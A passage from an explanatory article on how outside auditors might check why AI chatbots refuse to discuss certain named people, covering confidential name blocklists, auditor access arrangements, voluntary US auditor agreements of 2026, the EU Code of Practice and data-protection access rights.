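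Companies have a legitimate reason to keep a blocklist confidential, because it may name people who asked for privacy. An auditor checking one name doesn't need a copy of the list. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work inside a company's secure facilities, as more than 300 international inspectors do at nuclear sites, or use an interface that runs their tests without releasing the weights. Either arrangement would let an auditor search the list for "Mara Quill" and keep only the result.

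### What current rules give auditors

Access for outside auditors in the United States is still largely voluntary. In December 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force met with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Hiring an auditor also doesn't determine what the auditor may see. An auditor with filter logs could identify the source of a refusal in minutes, while one with an ordinary API account would face the same limits as any outsider.

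Separately, an executive order of June 2 lets the US government review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had finished the voluntary framework for these reviews but had not disclosed its contents.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is also voluntary but more specific about access. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit, with some exceptions, to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and to the versions with the fewest safety measures. Comparing the two could show whether a safeguard or the underlying model caused a refusal. But the chapter concerns severe risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so it doesn't give anyone the right to investigate why a chatbot won't discuss a novelist. Under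 the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, but journalists and independent researchers can't.

A real person in Quill's position may have a more useful right than an auditor has. EU data protection law lets people ask a company what personal data it holds about them, and an entry on a list of blocked names would probably count.
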